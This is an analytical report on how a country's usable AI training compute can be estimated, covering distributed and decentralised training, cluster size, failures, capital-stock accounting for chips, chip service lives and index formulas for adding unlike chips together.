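Whether computers in different places can train a model together depends on the speed of the links between them. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), computers on home internet connections, which upload about 60 million bits per second, would need about 8 days to exchange the gradients of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 once. The full training run requires about 235,000 such exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years. A single Nvidia rack with 72 chips has external links of 28.8 trillion bits per second and could send the same data in a second and a half.

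One cluster of 100,000 chips can train large models that ten separate clusters of 10,000 may not be able to. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. One cluster of 10,000 would need between one and four and a half years for the same number of operations, and by then the model would be out of date. Without fast links between them, ten such clusters could train ten smaller models in 90 to 165 days, but not one large one. They would be just as good as the large cluster for inference and small experiments, which together take up most of a developer's compute.

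Even the largest clusters hold only a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest, an Amazon campus in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, roughly 2.4% of all the AI compute sold by then. Colossus 2 now has about 1.2 million H100e, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger, but the world total has grown almost as fast. Developers also don't always use a whole cluster for one training run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000.

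Cluster size is much less of a barrier to training models that were at the frontier a few years ago. Lee (2025) reports that the largest data center at the time could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month.

### Training across several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls training "distributed" when it runs across separate sites, and "decentralised" when many different parties also contribute the chips. The evidence for distributed training by one company is much stronger than the evidence for decentralised training.

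Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, using data parallelism. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used chips on more than one campus to train large models. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the analyst Dylan Patel says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

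#### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, researchers planned a far larger run on paper. It would use 10 gigawatts of chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The model learns from 2,000 trillion tokens. Processing more text per step stops helping much beyond a certain point, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.1 billion tokens for a run this size. The run therefore needs about 1.8 million steps.
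2. To finish in 100 days, each step can take at most 4.8 seconds.
3. If the sites exchange gradients in a quarter of a second, the run takes at most 5% longer, even if the chips do nothing during the exchange.
4. A signal needs about 24 milliseconds to cross the network. With links of 6,000 trillion bits per second between neighbouring sites, sending the gradients of a model with 72 trillion weights brings the total to about 220 milliseconds.

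Each link between the data centres would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI puts the cost of the whole network at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The main obstacles are getting permits in many places, more points of failure and more complicated engineering. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer a single campus until they can't get enough power for it.

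#### Training over slower links

Sites without such fibre can exchange data less often. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their changes. In the original tests, sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If this pattern continues, ten clusters of 10,000 chips would do the work of about 64,000 chips in one place, and a network of 10,000 groups would need six times as many operations as a single cluster.

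A newer version avoids much of this penalty, at least for small models. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divided the chips into groups that never wait for one another. At every step, each group sends a small piece of its model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived. A model with 5 billion weights trained on eight groups averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 when trained the usual way.

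Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 billion bits per second. Sending one full set of the model's 16-bit gradients over such a link would take at least 38 seconds, which explains why Decoupled DiLoCo was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. In a simulation with eight data centres, it needed 0.84 billion bits per second, compared with 198 billion for conventional training.

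The method can also combine different chips. One run used two types of Google TPU, and the slowest group of chips lagged the fastest by 18% before the team added further delays. When the groups waited for each other, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. Without waiting, this rose to 100%, and the model was about as good. This could help a country whose chips come from several generations.

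These results come from much smaller training runs than those at the frontier. The 5-billion-weight model took roughly 3 × 10^22 operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, took more than 10,000 times as many. Nobody has published evidence that the quality holds up at that scale.

#### Pooling chips over the internet

Decentralised runs were even further behind in 2025. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) reports that contributors in five countries trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged data for 7 minutes, so communication took about 16% of the time. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models, and that the largest active network was effectively about 300 times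 slower than a leading data centre. The compute in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about 5-fold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubts that the networks can find enough chips to catch up this decade.

Chinese groups have run small tests too. DeepLink connected clusters in two cities 1,500 km apart, and *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a test system with 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centres. *GeoPipe* also notes that data centres usually share their long-distance links with other traffic, and that one slow link delays every chip in the run.

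Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, need much less communication between machines. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Separate machines can write the answers, and only the machines that update the weights need fast links. More than 800 scattered machines took part in training INTELLECT-2, and those that wrote answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. As developers shift compute towards this kind of training, cluster size limits a smaller share of the work.

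#### Does cluster size still limit a country?

Cluster size is no longer a hard limit for a company with a few large sites and the money for fibre, but it still is for a country whose chips belong to dozens of universities and small cloud providers with ordinary connections. Pilz and colleagues also warn against treating a poorly connected cluster as permanently weak, because its owner can usually replace the network for 10% to 20% of the system's cost.

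Europe is somewhere in between. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) puts Europe's operational capacity at the start of 2026 at about 123,000 H100e, compared with 1.4 million in the United States, and finds that Europe's clusters are each too small for frontier training. The American figure is about a tenth of what Epoch AI's sales estimates imply, so it presumably leaves out many sites, and the European one may too. If all 123,000 H100e worked on one run for 90 days at 30% of peak, they could perform about 2.9 × 10^26 operations, a little over half of Grok 4's total. Distributed training would make such a run possible in principle, but it would not increase Europe's total capacity.

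Distributed training also makes a treaty harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a government trying to cheat could train a large model across many sites of, say, 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. They suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave each group of, for example, 128 chips, which would still let the group answer users' questions. But Google's simulation cut the traffic between sites by a factor of more than 200, so a limit based on the traffic conventional training needs could be far too loose.

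### Failures and waiting

In conventional training, every chip has to finish a step before any chip can start the next one, so a single fault can stop the whole cluster. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure about every 53 minutes, a cluster of 150,000 every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million every 26 seconds.

Douillard and colleagues simulated what this does to goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful steps:

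| Chips in the run | Whole run stops at each failure | Run continues on the remaining chips | Eight independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |

Douillard and colleagues assumed the failure rate of once a year, which they call "aggressive", and chose the chip numbers arbitrarily. The table is therefore better evidence of how losses grow with cluster size than of how much any real cluster loses. Google's blog post compares the new method's 88% with 27% for conventional training, but 58% is the fairer comparison because modern systems can already keep training on the remaining chips when some fail.

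In the simulation, a run divided into eight groups loses about as much time to faults as a single conventional cluster with an eighth of the chips. Dividing a run between sites may make learning somewhat less efficient, but a fault then stops only one site instead of the whole run.

Chips also sit idle between jobs. Denain and Wu write that experiments lose time to waiting, failed jobs and debugging, while developers keep the chips busier during a final run. They don't estimate how much time is lost, and Epoch AI's figures for compute use don't include it. The only available figure for a whole country is Corvino's rough assumption of 20% for China.

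### The share of peak that a job reaches

Even while a job runs, waiting for data keeps the chips well below their peak rate. For the main phase of training, when a model learns from a large body of text, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of peak. Epoch AI assumes 30% for its 10-gigawatt run. These are working assumptions, not measurements of particular runs.

Denain and Wu chose a lower range than Epoch AI normally uses because the Chinese companies they studied trained on H800s. Nvidia designed that chip for China with the same peak rate as the H100 but slower links and memory. Two countries with the same H100e total can therefore get different amounts of training from their chips.

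Reinforcement learning reaches an even smaller share of peak, because much of it consists of generating text. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% in their main text, but 1% to 10% in the appendix that describes the calculation. Reinforcement learning can therefore occupy a cluster for months while adding little to a count of operations.

### Working through 1 million H100e

Suppose a country's companies have bought 1 million H100e. Each H100e can perform 10^15 FP16 operations per second, so together they could perform 7.8 × 10^27 operations if they all ran at peak for 90 days. The next table applies a low and a high value for each loss. The last two columns give the number of H100s that could do the remaining work if they ran continuously at peak.

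| Share that remains | Low | High | H100s left (low) | H100s left (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed and powered | 0.60 | 0.90 | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| Free for training | 0.20 | 0.75 | 120,000 | 675,000 |
| Within reach of one job | 0.10 | 0.80 | 12,000 | 540,000 |
| Not lost to failures and waiting | 0.70 | 0.95 | 8,400 | 513,000 |
| Share of peak reached | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1,260 | 180,000 |

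The result is between 9.8 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^27 operations, which ranges from just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 for one model to about 140 times that threshold.

Some of these shares have better support than others:

- *Installed and powered* follows from delays of six weeks to six months in a fast-growing stock.
- *Free for training* is 0.20 if the country resembles the world as a whole, where the five leading developers use 38% of running compute and perhaps half of that goes to R&D. It is 0.75 if the whole country divides its chips as OpenAI did in 2024.
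- *Within reach of one job* is the least certain. The low value assumes that a run has to stay in one cluster. In June 2026 Horinger had about 2% of China's official total. If a fifth of China's chips were free for training, and all of Horinger's were among them, Horinger would hold about a tenth of the free chips. The high value assumes that training across sites works at full scale and reaches all but the smallest clusters.
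- *Not lost to failures and waiting* runs from roughly the worst to nearly the best result in the simulation with 150,000 chips.
- *Share of peak reached* is Denain and Wu's range.

The high result is about 140 times the low one, and cluster access accounts for the largest part of that difference. Its high value is 8 times its low value, compared with 3.75 times for the chips free for training, 2.3 for the share of peak, 1.5 for installation and 1.4 for failures, the smallest factor. If training across sites worked well enough in both cases to put 0.8 of the free chips within reach, the low result would rise to 7.8 × 10^25 and the gap would shrink to a factor of 18.

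The five shares are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest at once. If the errors were independent and each pair of values marked a 90% range, the 90% range for the result would be about 3 × 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^26. In practice, some of the errors are correlated. A government that orders companies to hand over their chips would probably also pay to link the clusters, which would raise two of the shares together. A run confined to 12,000 chips would lose very little time to failures, so the low case is slightly too pessimistic.

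The calculation also assumes that developers use every chip available for training on a single run. If they kept running their usual experiments, the run would get only about 10% to 23% of those chips, and even the high case would fall to about 3 × 10^26 operations.

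## How would a statistical office measure the stock of AI chips?

The calculation above assumed that all 1 million H100e bought by a country's companies still worked. Statistical offices face the same problem with lathes, lorries and office computers, because firms report what they spend on new equipment each year but hardly anyone counts the machines still in use. Most offices therefore estimate the stock from past purchases, using the perpetual inventory method. The standard guide to this method is the OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009).

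### Adding up past purchases

The method has four steps:

1. List the purchases of each year, called a vintage, in comparable units. Statisticians divide spending by a price index that allows for improvements in quality. For AI chips, the H100e does a similar job without prices.
2. Choose a retirement pattern, which gives the share of a vintage still in use at each age.
3. Choose an age-efficiency profile, which gives the work an old machine does as a share of what it did when new.
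4. Multiply the three figures for each vintage and add up the results.

In symbols, the stock in year t is:

K(t) = Σ I(t − a) × S(a) × g(a)

Here a is the age of a vintage, I is the amount bought, S is the share surviving, and g is the efficiency of the surviving chips. If a country bought 300,000 H100e two years ago, and 95% of them survive and run as fast as when new, that vintage adds 285,000 H100e to the stock.

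Two totals described earlier use simple versions of this formula. Epoch AI's running total of chip sales sets S and g to 1 at every age. CAICT's sales-based total for 2021 in effect assumes that every server works perfectly for six years and then leaves the stock. Assuming a four-year life would have made CAICT's total only about 12% smaller, because the total was growing quickly.

Annual data can also distort the estimate. The OECD formula for the stock at mid-year counts half of that year's purchases, on the assumption that firms buy evenly through the year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, only about 39% of a year's chips have arrived by the end of June, so the formula counts too many. Most countries calculate capital stocks only once a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates sales by quarter, which suits a fast-growing stock better.

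### Gross, productive and wealth stocks

The same purchases can produce three different stocks:

- The **gross stock** counts all surviving machines as if they were new.
- The **productive stock** reduces each surviving machine by the efficiency it has lost.
- The **wealth stock** counts each surviving machine at its present market value. Statisticians also call it the net stock, and it is the one that belongs in a balance sheet.

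For a machine that wears out gradually, the gross, productive and net stocks all differ. The OECD warns that the gross stock is a good guide to productive capacity only if machines keep their full efficiency until they fail. AI chips come close to this because their peak rate doesn't fall with age, so their gross and productive stocks are practically the same. Old chips may need more repairs, which reduce their running time but don't slow them down.

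The market value of a chip falls much faster than its speed, because a buyer pays for the income the chip will earn over the rest of its life. The next table follows a chip that works perfectly for five years and then fails. It assumes that the rent for a given amount of computing falls 30% a year and that investors discount future income at 5%. Each figure is a percentage of the figure for a new chip.

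| Age in years | Peak operations per second | Rent over the next year | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 65 |
| 2 | 100 | 49 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 34 | 22 |
| 4 | 100 | 24 | 9 |

A chip that has lost 60% of its value after two years can still do as much training as when it was new. A government that judged a rival's training capacity by the market value of its chips would wrongly conclude that the capacity had fallen.

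Most of the loss comes from falling prices rather than age. After a year, a new chip of the same type would cost 30% less, and the one-year-old chip is worth only 8% less than the new one. The OECD manual cites a similar result from a study of personal computers by Geske, Ramey and Shapiro. After allowing for obsolescence, they found that resold computers had lost almost no value through age.

### Capital services and the user cost

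Statisticians use the term "capital services" for the work that a stock delivers over a period. One million H100e running at peak for a year would deliver about 3.2 × 10^28 FP16 operations.

National accountants rarely observe this flow, so they assume it is proportional to the productive stock. If the stock grows 10%, they record 10% more services. This works as long as firms use their machines about as heavily as before. The method would miss the increase in services if a country bought no new chips but doubled the utilisation of its existing ones, and it would count services from chips that do not yet have a building to house them. The losses described in the previous section therefore need a separate estimate.

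To put a price on the services, statisticians calculate the user cost, which is what it costs to hold a machine for a year. The OECD's approximate formula is:

user cost = purchase price × (real interest rate − expected real price change + depreciation rate)

Depreciation here means only the loss from ageing. Take a chip that costs $30,000, with the assumptions of the table. The interest rate is 5%, the price change is −30%, and the loss from ageing in the first year is 8%. Subtracting a negative number adds it, so:

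$30,000 × (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.08) = $12,900 a year, or about $1.47 an hour

The manual also includes a shorter formula that omits the price change, for assets whose prices move roughly in line with inflation. For this chip, it would give only $3,900 a year. A ministry that used it to budget for a public cluster would leave out more than two thirds of the cost of owning the cluster.

Actual rents provide a rough check on the user cost, though they should be higher because they also cover the rest of the server, electricity, staff and profit. According to Epoch AI, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. The table's assumption comes from this fall of roughly 30%, although two years is a weak basis for a trend.

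The price term is also the hardest to estimate. The OECD manual quotes Baldwin and Gu, who say practitioners are uneasy about including gains and losses that swing widely from year to year. If a shortage raised chip prices by 15% in a year, the same formula would give a user cost of about −2%. Statisticians usually smooth the price changes to avoid such results.

User costs also serve as weights when statisticians combine different types of machine, which is the subject of the next section.

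### Two countries with the same total

Suppose that countries A and B each bought 1.3 million H100e from 2024 to 2026. A's purchases tripled every year, while B's grew by 20% a year. For simplicity, each year's chips arrive on 31 December, so the oldest are two years old at the end of 2026.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in 2024 | 100,000 | 357,000 |
| Bought in 2025 | 300,000 | 429,000 |
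| Bought in 2026 | 900,000 | 514,000 |
| Gross and productive stock, nothing retired | 1,300,000 | 1,300,000 |
| The same stock without the 2024 vintage | 1,200,000 | 943,000 |
| Wealth stock, in H100e of new chips of equal value | 1,258,000 | 1,200,000 |

Retiring the oldest vintage removes about 8% of A's stock and 27% of B's. How long chips last therefore has little effect on A's total, because most of its chips are new, but a large effect on B's.

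The wealth stock is only 3% below the productive stock for A and 8% below it for B, because the table values every chip at 2026 prices. The difference becomes large when monetary values are compared across two years. If A bought nothing in 2027, the market value of its chips would fall by about 37% by the end of that year, but A could still train the same models.

#### Can Epoch AI ignore retirements?

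Epoch AI justifies leaving retired chips in its totals by arguing that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that old chips are a small part of a fast-growing stock. The argument is easy to test. If sales have always grown at the same rate and every chip fails at the same age, the share of all chips ever sold that has already gone depends only on those two numbers:

| Growth in sales | 3-year life | 5-year life | 7-year life |
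|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 4% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 2.5 times a year | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50% a year | 30% | 13% | 6% |
| 20% a year | 58% | 40% | 28% |

Epoch AI's decision to ignore retirements is sound at the recent growth rate of about 2.5 times a year. Even if chips lasted only three years, retirements would remove just 6% of the total, far less than the margin of error in Epoch AI's estimates. If growth slowed to 50% a year and stayed there for several years, ignoring retirements would become one of the largest errors in the total.

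Chips fail at different ages, and in a fast-growing stock early failures matter more than late ones because most of the chips are young. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year and 5% of the surviving chips failed every year from the start, about 3% of all chips sold would have failed.

A statistical office that applied its usual method would subtract far more. The OECD recommends a geometric pattern, in which a vintage loses the same percentage every year, because it fits most groups of machines and is easy to calculate. A common rule of thumb sets the yearly loss at 2 divided by the average life, which is 40% for a five-year life, though the OECD notes that no broad evidence supports this rule. At 2.5-fold yearly growth, a 40% loss would cut the total by 21%. The geometric pattern combines retirement with gradual wear, but chips don't slow down, so it would understate the operations available.

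#### When purchases stop

Retirements matter most for a country that can no longer buy chips. Suppose its stock grew 2.5 times a year until an export ban cut off all supply, and that chips last exactly five years. Two years after the ban, 6% of the chips would be gone, rising to 16% after three years, 40% after four and all of them after five. In practice the decline would be more gradual, but it would still start slowly, so the government that imposed the ban would see almost no decline in the first two years.

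A treaty ceiling would have a similar effect, because it would stop the growth that makes retirements negligible today. A country at its ceiling would buy chips only to replace old ones. With a limit of 1 million H100e and a five-year service life, it would replace about 200,000 H100e a year, but a country that claimed a three-year life could ask for about 333,000. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on service lives before signing, even though they can ignore them when measuring today's stocks.

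### Which stock for which decision?

A treaty ceiling should apply to the gross stock, but with a stricter definition of retirement than statisticians use. The OECD counts a machine as retired when its owner scraps, exports or abandons it. An abandoned chip in a warehouse could be back in use within weeks, so inspectors should subtract only destroyed or exported chips.

An export quota limits purchases, the first term of the formula. To know how a quota will affect the buyer's capacity, the exporting government has to add the chips the buyer already has to these purchases and subtract those that will wear out.

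For a legal threshold on training, the regulator needs to measure capital services, specifically those a single cluster can deliver over a training run.

For a national plan, the productive stock gives the capacity that researchers and companies can expect in later years, and the user cost gives the price of maintaining it. The wealth stock helps the finance ministry, which records the assets on the government's balance sheet, and banks that accept chips as security for loans, but it is a poor measure of capability for any of the four decisions.

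### How long do AI chips last?

A chip's service life could mean the period over which its owner writes off the cost, the time until it breaks, or the time until running it is no longer profitable, and these can differ by years.

Large cloud companies publish estimates of how long their servers will remain in use. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of development in AI, while Meta lengthened the estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years. Neither estimate is specific to AI chips.

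In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of depreciating their chips over too many years. He said that Nvidia releases new chips every two to three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they use them for that long.

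The dispute matters much more to shareholders than to anyone counting compute. Writing off a $30,000 chip over three years instead of six doubles its yearly cost from $5,000 to $10,000, but the same change would lower an estimate of the world's chips by only about 6% at current growth. Burry's point about product cycles is also about value, and a chip that has lost most of its value may still be running.

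#### Breaking down

Failure rates are harder to interpret because most records count interruptions, which a technician can often fix. Meta reported in 2024 that a run on 16,384 H100s for its Llama 3 models had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. About half came from the chips or their memory, which is roughly one fault for every 11 or 12 years of chip operation. Douillard and colleagues assumed one a year in their simulation.

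Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, about 9% of chips would fail each year, and retirements would reduce a total growing 2.5-fold a year by about 6%. The evidence covers less than two months with fairly new chips, so it is a poor guide to how chips hold up in their fifth year.

#### Earning their keep

An owner has reason to switch off a working chip when its rent no longer covers the cost of running it. In Epoch AI's model, an H100 draws 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. If cooling adds a fifth and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs about 17 cents an hour. Assuming rent starts at $2 an hour and falls 30% a year, it would cover the electricity for about seven years. Repair and staff costs would shorten that somewhat.

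A shortage of power can lead companies to retire chips much earlier. In the same model, an Nvidia GB200 draws 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e, so replacing H100s with GB200s would provide about 76% more peak operations for the same power. A company that can't get a bigger grid connection may replace its H100s while they are still profitable. The OECD manual describes a similar case from research by Diewert and Harper, in which rising wages, rather than scarce electricity, lead firms to retire machines early.

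A chip that one company removes may be used again elsewhere. The OECD warns that companies often report how long they kept a machine rather than how long it lasted, which makes estimates of service lives too short. If an American cloud company sold its old chips to an operator in another country, the American stock would fall and the other country's would rise, but the world total would not change.

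Second-hand prices could in principle show how buyers expect chips to age. But an October 2024 draft of the new SNA, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2024), cautions that few owners may sell, the machines on sale may differ from those that owners keep, and prices may be close to scrap value. All three problems could apply to AI chips, since a handful of companies own most of them. In a country under export controls, the price of a used chip would also include a scarcity premium.

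Other evidence suggests that chips stay in use for several years. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's rental contracts are reportedly long, so chips stay in its fleet for years while it adds new ones. No one has yet observed a large group of modern AI chips over their full lives, but the accounting lives, the electricity calculation and such contracts together make five years a reasonable central assumption, with a range of three to seven.

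An error in the assumed service life changes the estimated stock much less for AI chips than for most equipment. In a Canadian test reported in the OECD manual, halving the service lives of manufacturing equipment cut the gross stock by up to 50%. For a stock of AI chips growing 2.5-fold a year, halving a five-year life would cut it by about 9%.

### What official statistics record

National accounts treat a company's purchase of an AI server as investment, which adds the server to the country's capital stock. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis includes servers in "computers and peripheral equipment", a category that also covers laptops and printers, so working out the number of AI chips from the total requires further data.

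When a country imports a server, statisticians count it as investment and subtract the same amount as an import when they calculate gross domestic product (GDP). The purchase itself therefore adds almost nothing to GDP, although the country now has more compute. A government that looked only at GDP growth could miss much of an AI build-out, but it would see the build-out in the investment and import figures.

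A company that rents chips from a cloud provider records only a current expense, because the chips stay on the provider's books. The new System of National Accounts (SNA) has a chapter on digitalisation, and the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records a complaint that the draft didn't explain AI services. The drafters proposed adding the words "including artificial intelligence computing services" to a paragraph on cloud computing. This would classify these services but wouldn't require countries to report them separately.

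The standard will also take time to reach published figures. *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7* (Sanchez-Munez 2026) gives 2029–30 as the target for countries to adopt it. The October 2024 draft recommends that countries publish an additional table of capital services. That table would be a natural place to report compute if countries separated AI servers from other equipment.

Britain already publishes the value of its productive assets by type, and their depreciation, in an annual release called *Capital stocks and fixed capital consumption, UK*. These are wealth figures in pounds, and the depreciation depends on assumed service lives, which differ between countries. Pionnier, Zinni and Baret (2022), in *A sensitivity analysis of capital and MFP measurement to asset depreciation patterns*, found that using other countries' depreciation rates would cut the measured capital stock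 of the American private sector by up to a third, though growth rates changed less. Anyone comparing national compute stocks should apply the same service lives to every country, unless there is evidence that chips last longer in some than in others.

#### What surveys could add

Statistical offices already have most of the tools for a better count:

- *Investment surveys* ask companies what they spend on equipment. An office could add a question about the number and model of AI chips.
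- *Discard surveys* ask what companies got rid of. The Dutch statistical office has run one for manufacturers since 1991, and it separates machines that owners scrapped from those they sold second-hand. Extending it to data centres would provide the missing evidence on service lives.
- *Wealth surveys*, which Japan has used, count existing assets directly, so they need no assumptions about survival.
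- *Fire insurance records* list insured equipment. The OECD notes that very large companies often don't buy such insurance, and in AI those are the companies with most of the chips.

Company accounts could also help estimate service lives. In the 1970s Atkinson and Mairesse used the accounts of 124 French manufacturers to estimate how long they kept their equipment. They added up each firm's past investments, tried different service lives, and chose the one that best reproduced the value of equipment on the firm's books. They estimated a service life of between 16 and 21 years. The same calculation would work for cloud companies that publish the original cost of the servers they still own, although it would measure how long a company keeps its servers, not when they stop working.

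Offices that start counting late need to estimate what companies bought earlier. The OECD suggests dividing the first year's purchases by the sum of the growth rate and the depreciation rate. If purchases were growing 2.5-fold a year (a growth rate of 150%) and no chips had failed, the starting stock would equal two thirds of the first year's purchases. Four years later, those older chips would make up less than 3% of the total, so even a large error in the starting estimate would have little effect.

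A survey of AI chips would be unusually small because so few companies own them, but having so few owners also makes the results harder to publish. Statistical offices normally withhold a figure that would reveal one company's data. In a country where two companies own nearly all the chips, each could subtract its own holdings from the national total to estimate the other's. The office could give the total to a regulator or a treaty inspector only if the law allowed it, and in many countries the law forbids using survey answers for enforcement.

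## What weights should be used to add unlike chips together?

A perfect survey of a country's data centres would still produce only a list of chips by model. To turn the list into one figure, somebody has to decide how many H100s a B200 is worth. That number is a weight, and every national total has the same form:

total = Σ n(i) × w(i)

Here n(i) is the number of chips of type i and w(i) is the weight of one such chip. South Korea's GPU count gives every chip a weight of 1, while H100e weights each chip by its peak operation rate. Statisticians call a weighted total of unlike items an index number. H100e is about the simplest kind, because it uses one characteristic of each chip and keeps the same weights in every country and year.

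One characteristic is sometimes enough to add unlike products together. If bottles of water vary in size, for example, an analyst can count ounces instead of bottles (Rodriguez 2026). Notebook computers differ in too many ways for that, and AI chips are more like notebooks than water. Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that the average price of notebooks had risen because buyers had moved to better models, so the average was a poor guide to inflation.

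### Two fleets and seven answers

Suppose that country C has mostly new chips and country D has a larger but older fleet. The fleets are invented, but the chip specifications are real. The A100's come from *Agora*, a 2025 paper by McDougall and colleagues on cloud prices (not the paper of the same name on training over the internet), and the B200's come from AIMultiple's *GPU Models* (2026). The rents in C are median on-demand prices for November 2026 from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), which uses cloud companies' listings. The rents in D are invented and assume that export controls have made new chips scarce there.

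| Chip | FP16 rate (trillions per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Rent in C ($/hour) | Rent in D ($/hour) | Chips in C | Chips in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.04 | 1.94 | 1.50 | 100,000 | 1,500,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 3.92 | 5.00 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.20 | 7.99 | 14.00 | 300,000 | 50,000 |

C is 29% ahead of D by peak operations (1,003 EFLOPS to 778) but 11% behind by memory bandwidth. Weighting chips by rent gives two more answers, because each country has its own rents.

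There are four standard formulas for using prices as weights. In each, q is the number of chips of one type, p is the rent, and the sums run over all types:

- *Laspeyres* values both fleets at the rents of the base country, here D: L = Σ p(D) q(C) ÷ Σ p(D) q(D).
- *Paasche* values both at the rents of the other country: P = Σ p(C) q(C) ÷ Σ p(C) q(D).
- *Fisher* is the geometric mean of the two: F = √(L × P).
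- *Törnqvist* takes the ratio q(C) ÷ q(D) for each chip, raises it to the power of that chip's average share in the two countries' rental values, and multiplies the results.

A comparison of two years instead of two countries uses the earlier year as D and the later year as C.

| How the chips are weighted | C's fleet as a multiple of D's |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 0.40 |
| Peak operations (H100e) | 1.29 |
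| Memory bandwidth | 0.89 |
| Rents in C (Paasche) | 0.92 |
| Rents in D (Laspeyres) | 1.48 |
| Fisher | 1.17 |
| Törnqvist | 1.00 |

Even without the raw count, the answers run from 0.89 to 1.48, and they disagree about which country has more.

The Paasche and Laspeyres figures differ because countries tend to hold more of whatever is cheap for them, so a fleet looks bigger at the other country's prices than at its own. D's rents put a high value on B200s, and C has many of them. The economist Alexander Gerschenkron noticed the same effect in comparisons of Soviet and American industrial output.

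The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two one-sided indexes, and economists have good theoretical reasons for preferring it, or the Törnqvist index, to either of them. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes usually give very similar results for two neighbouring years. Here they differ by 17%, because C has six times as many B200s as D and D has fifteen times as many A100s as C. When two fleets differ that much, no formula can make the comparison precise. The Törnqvist index also cannot be used if one country has none of a chip that the other has, because the ratio of their quantities is then zero or infinite.

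The choice of weights also affects measured growth. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates annual US use of AI compute from electricity use, the mix of chips and a set of rental prices. In 2025, compute use grew 214% measured in H100e and 142% measured in dollars. Because the paper holds each chip's rent constant over time, the dollar figure also measures quantity, with rents as weights. From 2023 to 2025 the H100e figure rose 9.8-fold and the rent-weighted figure 5.9-fold. The difference comes entirely from the shift to newer chips, which rent for less per operation.

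Korinek and McKelvey say that counts of operations probably understate the improvement in chips, because they leave out better memory and faster links. But their own rental prices suggest the opposite, because newer chips rent for less per operation. If customers valued the better memory and links more than the extra arithmetic, newer chips would cost more per operation.

### What a good index should do

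Index theory has a list of tests for such formulas. Four of them matter here:

- *Identity*: if C and D have the same chips, the index is 1.
- *Proportionality*: if C has exactly three times as many of every chip as D, the index is 3.
- *Reversal*: the index of C relative to D, multiplied by the index of D relative to C, is 1. Statisticians call this time reversal when they compare years.
- *Transitivity*: comparing C with D directly gives the same result as comparing C with a third country and that country with D.

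All four price formulas satisfy identity and proportionality, so the choice of weights matters only to the extent that the fleets differ in their mix of chips. If two countries bought the same models in the same proportions, every row of the table would give the same ratio.

The Laspeyres and Paasche formulas fail the reversal test because their results depend on which country is the base. A Laspeyres index puts C at 1.48 times D when D is the base, but puts D at 1.09 times C when C is the base, so each country finds the other ahead when it uses itself as the base. The Fisher and Törnqvist formulas pass the reversal test but fail transitivity.

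H100e passes all four tests because ratios between sums that use the same fixed weights are always consistent with each other. Chip counts and memory bandwidth totals pass for the same reason. Passing the tests therefore shows only that a method is consistent, and its weights may still be wrong.

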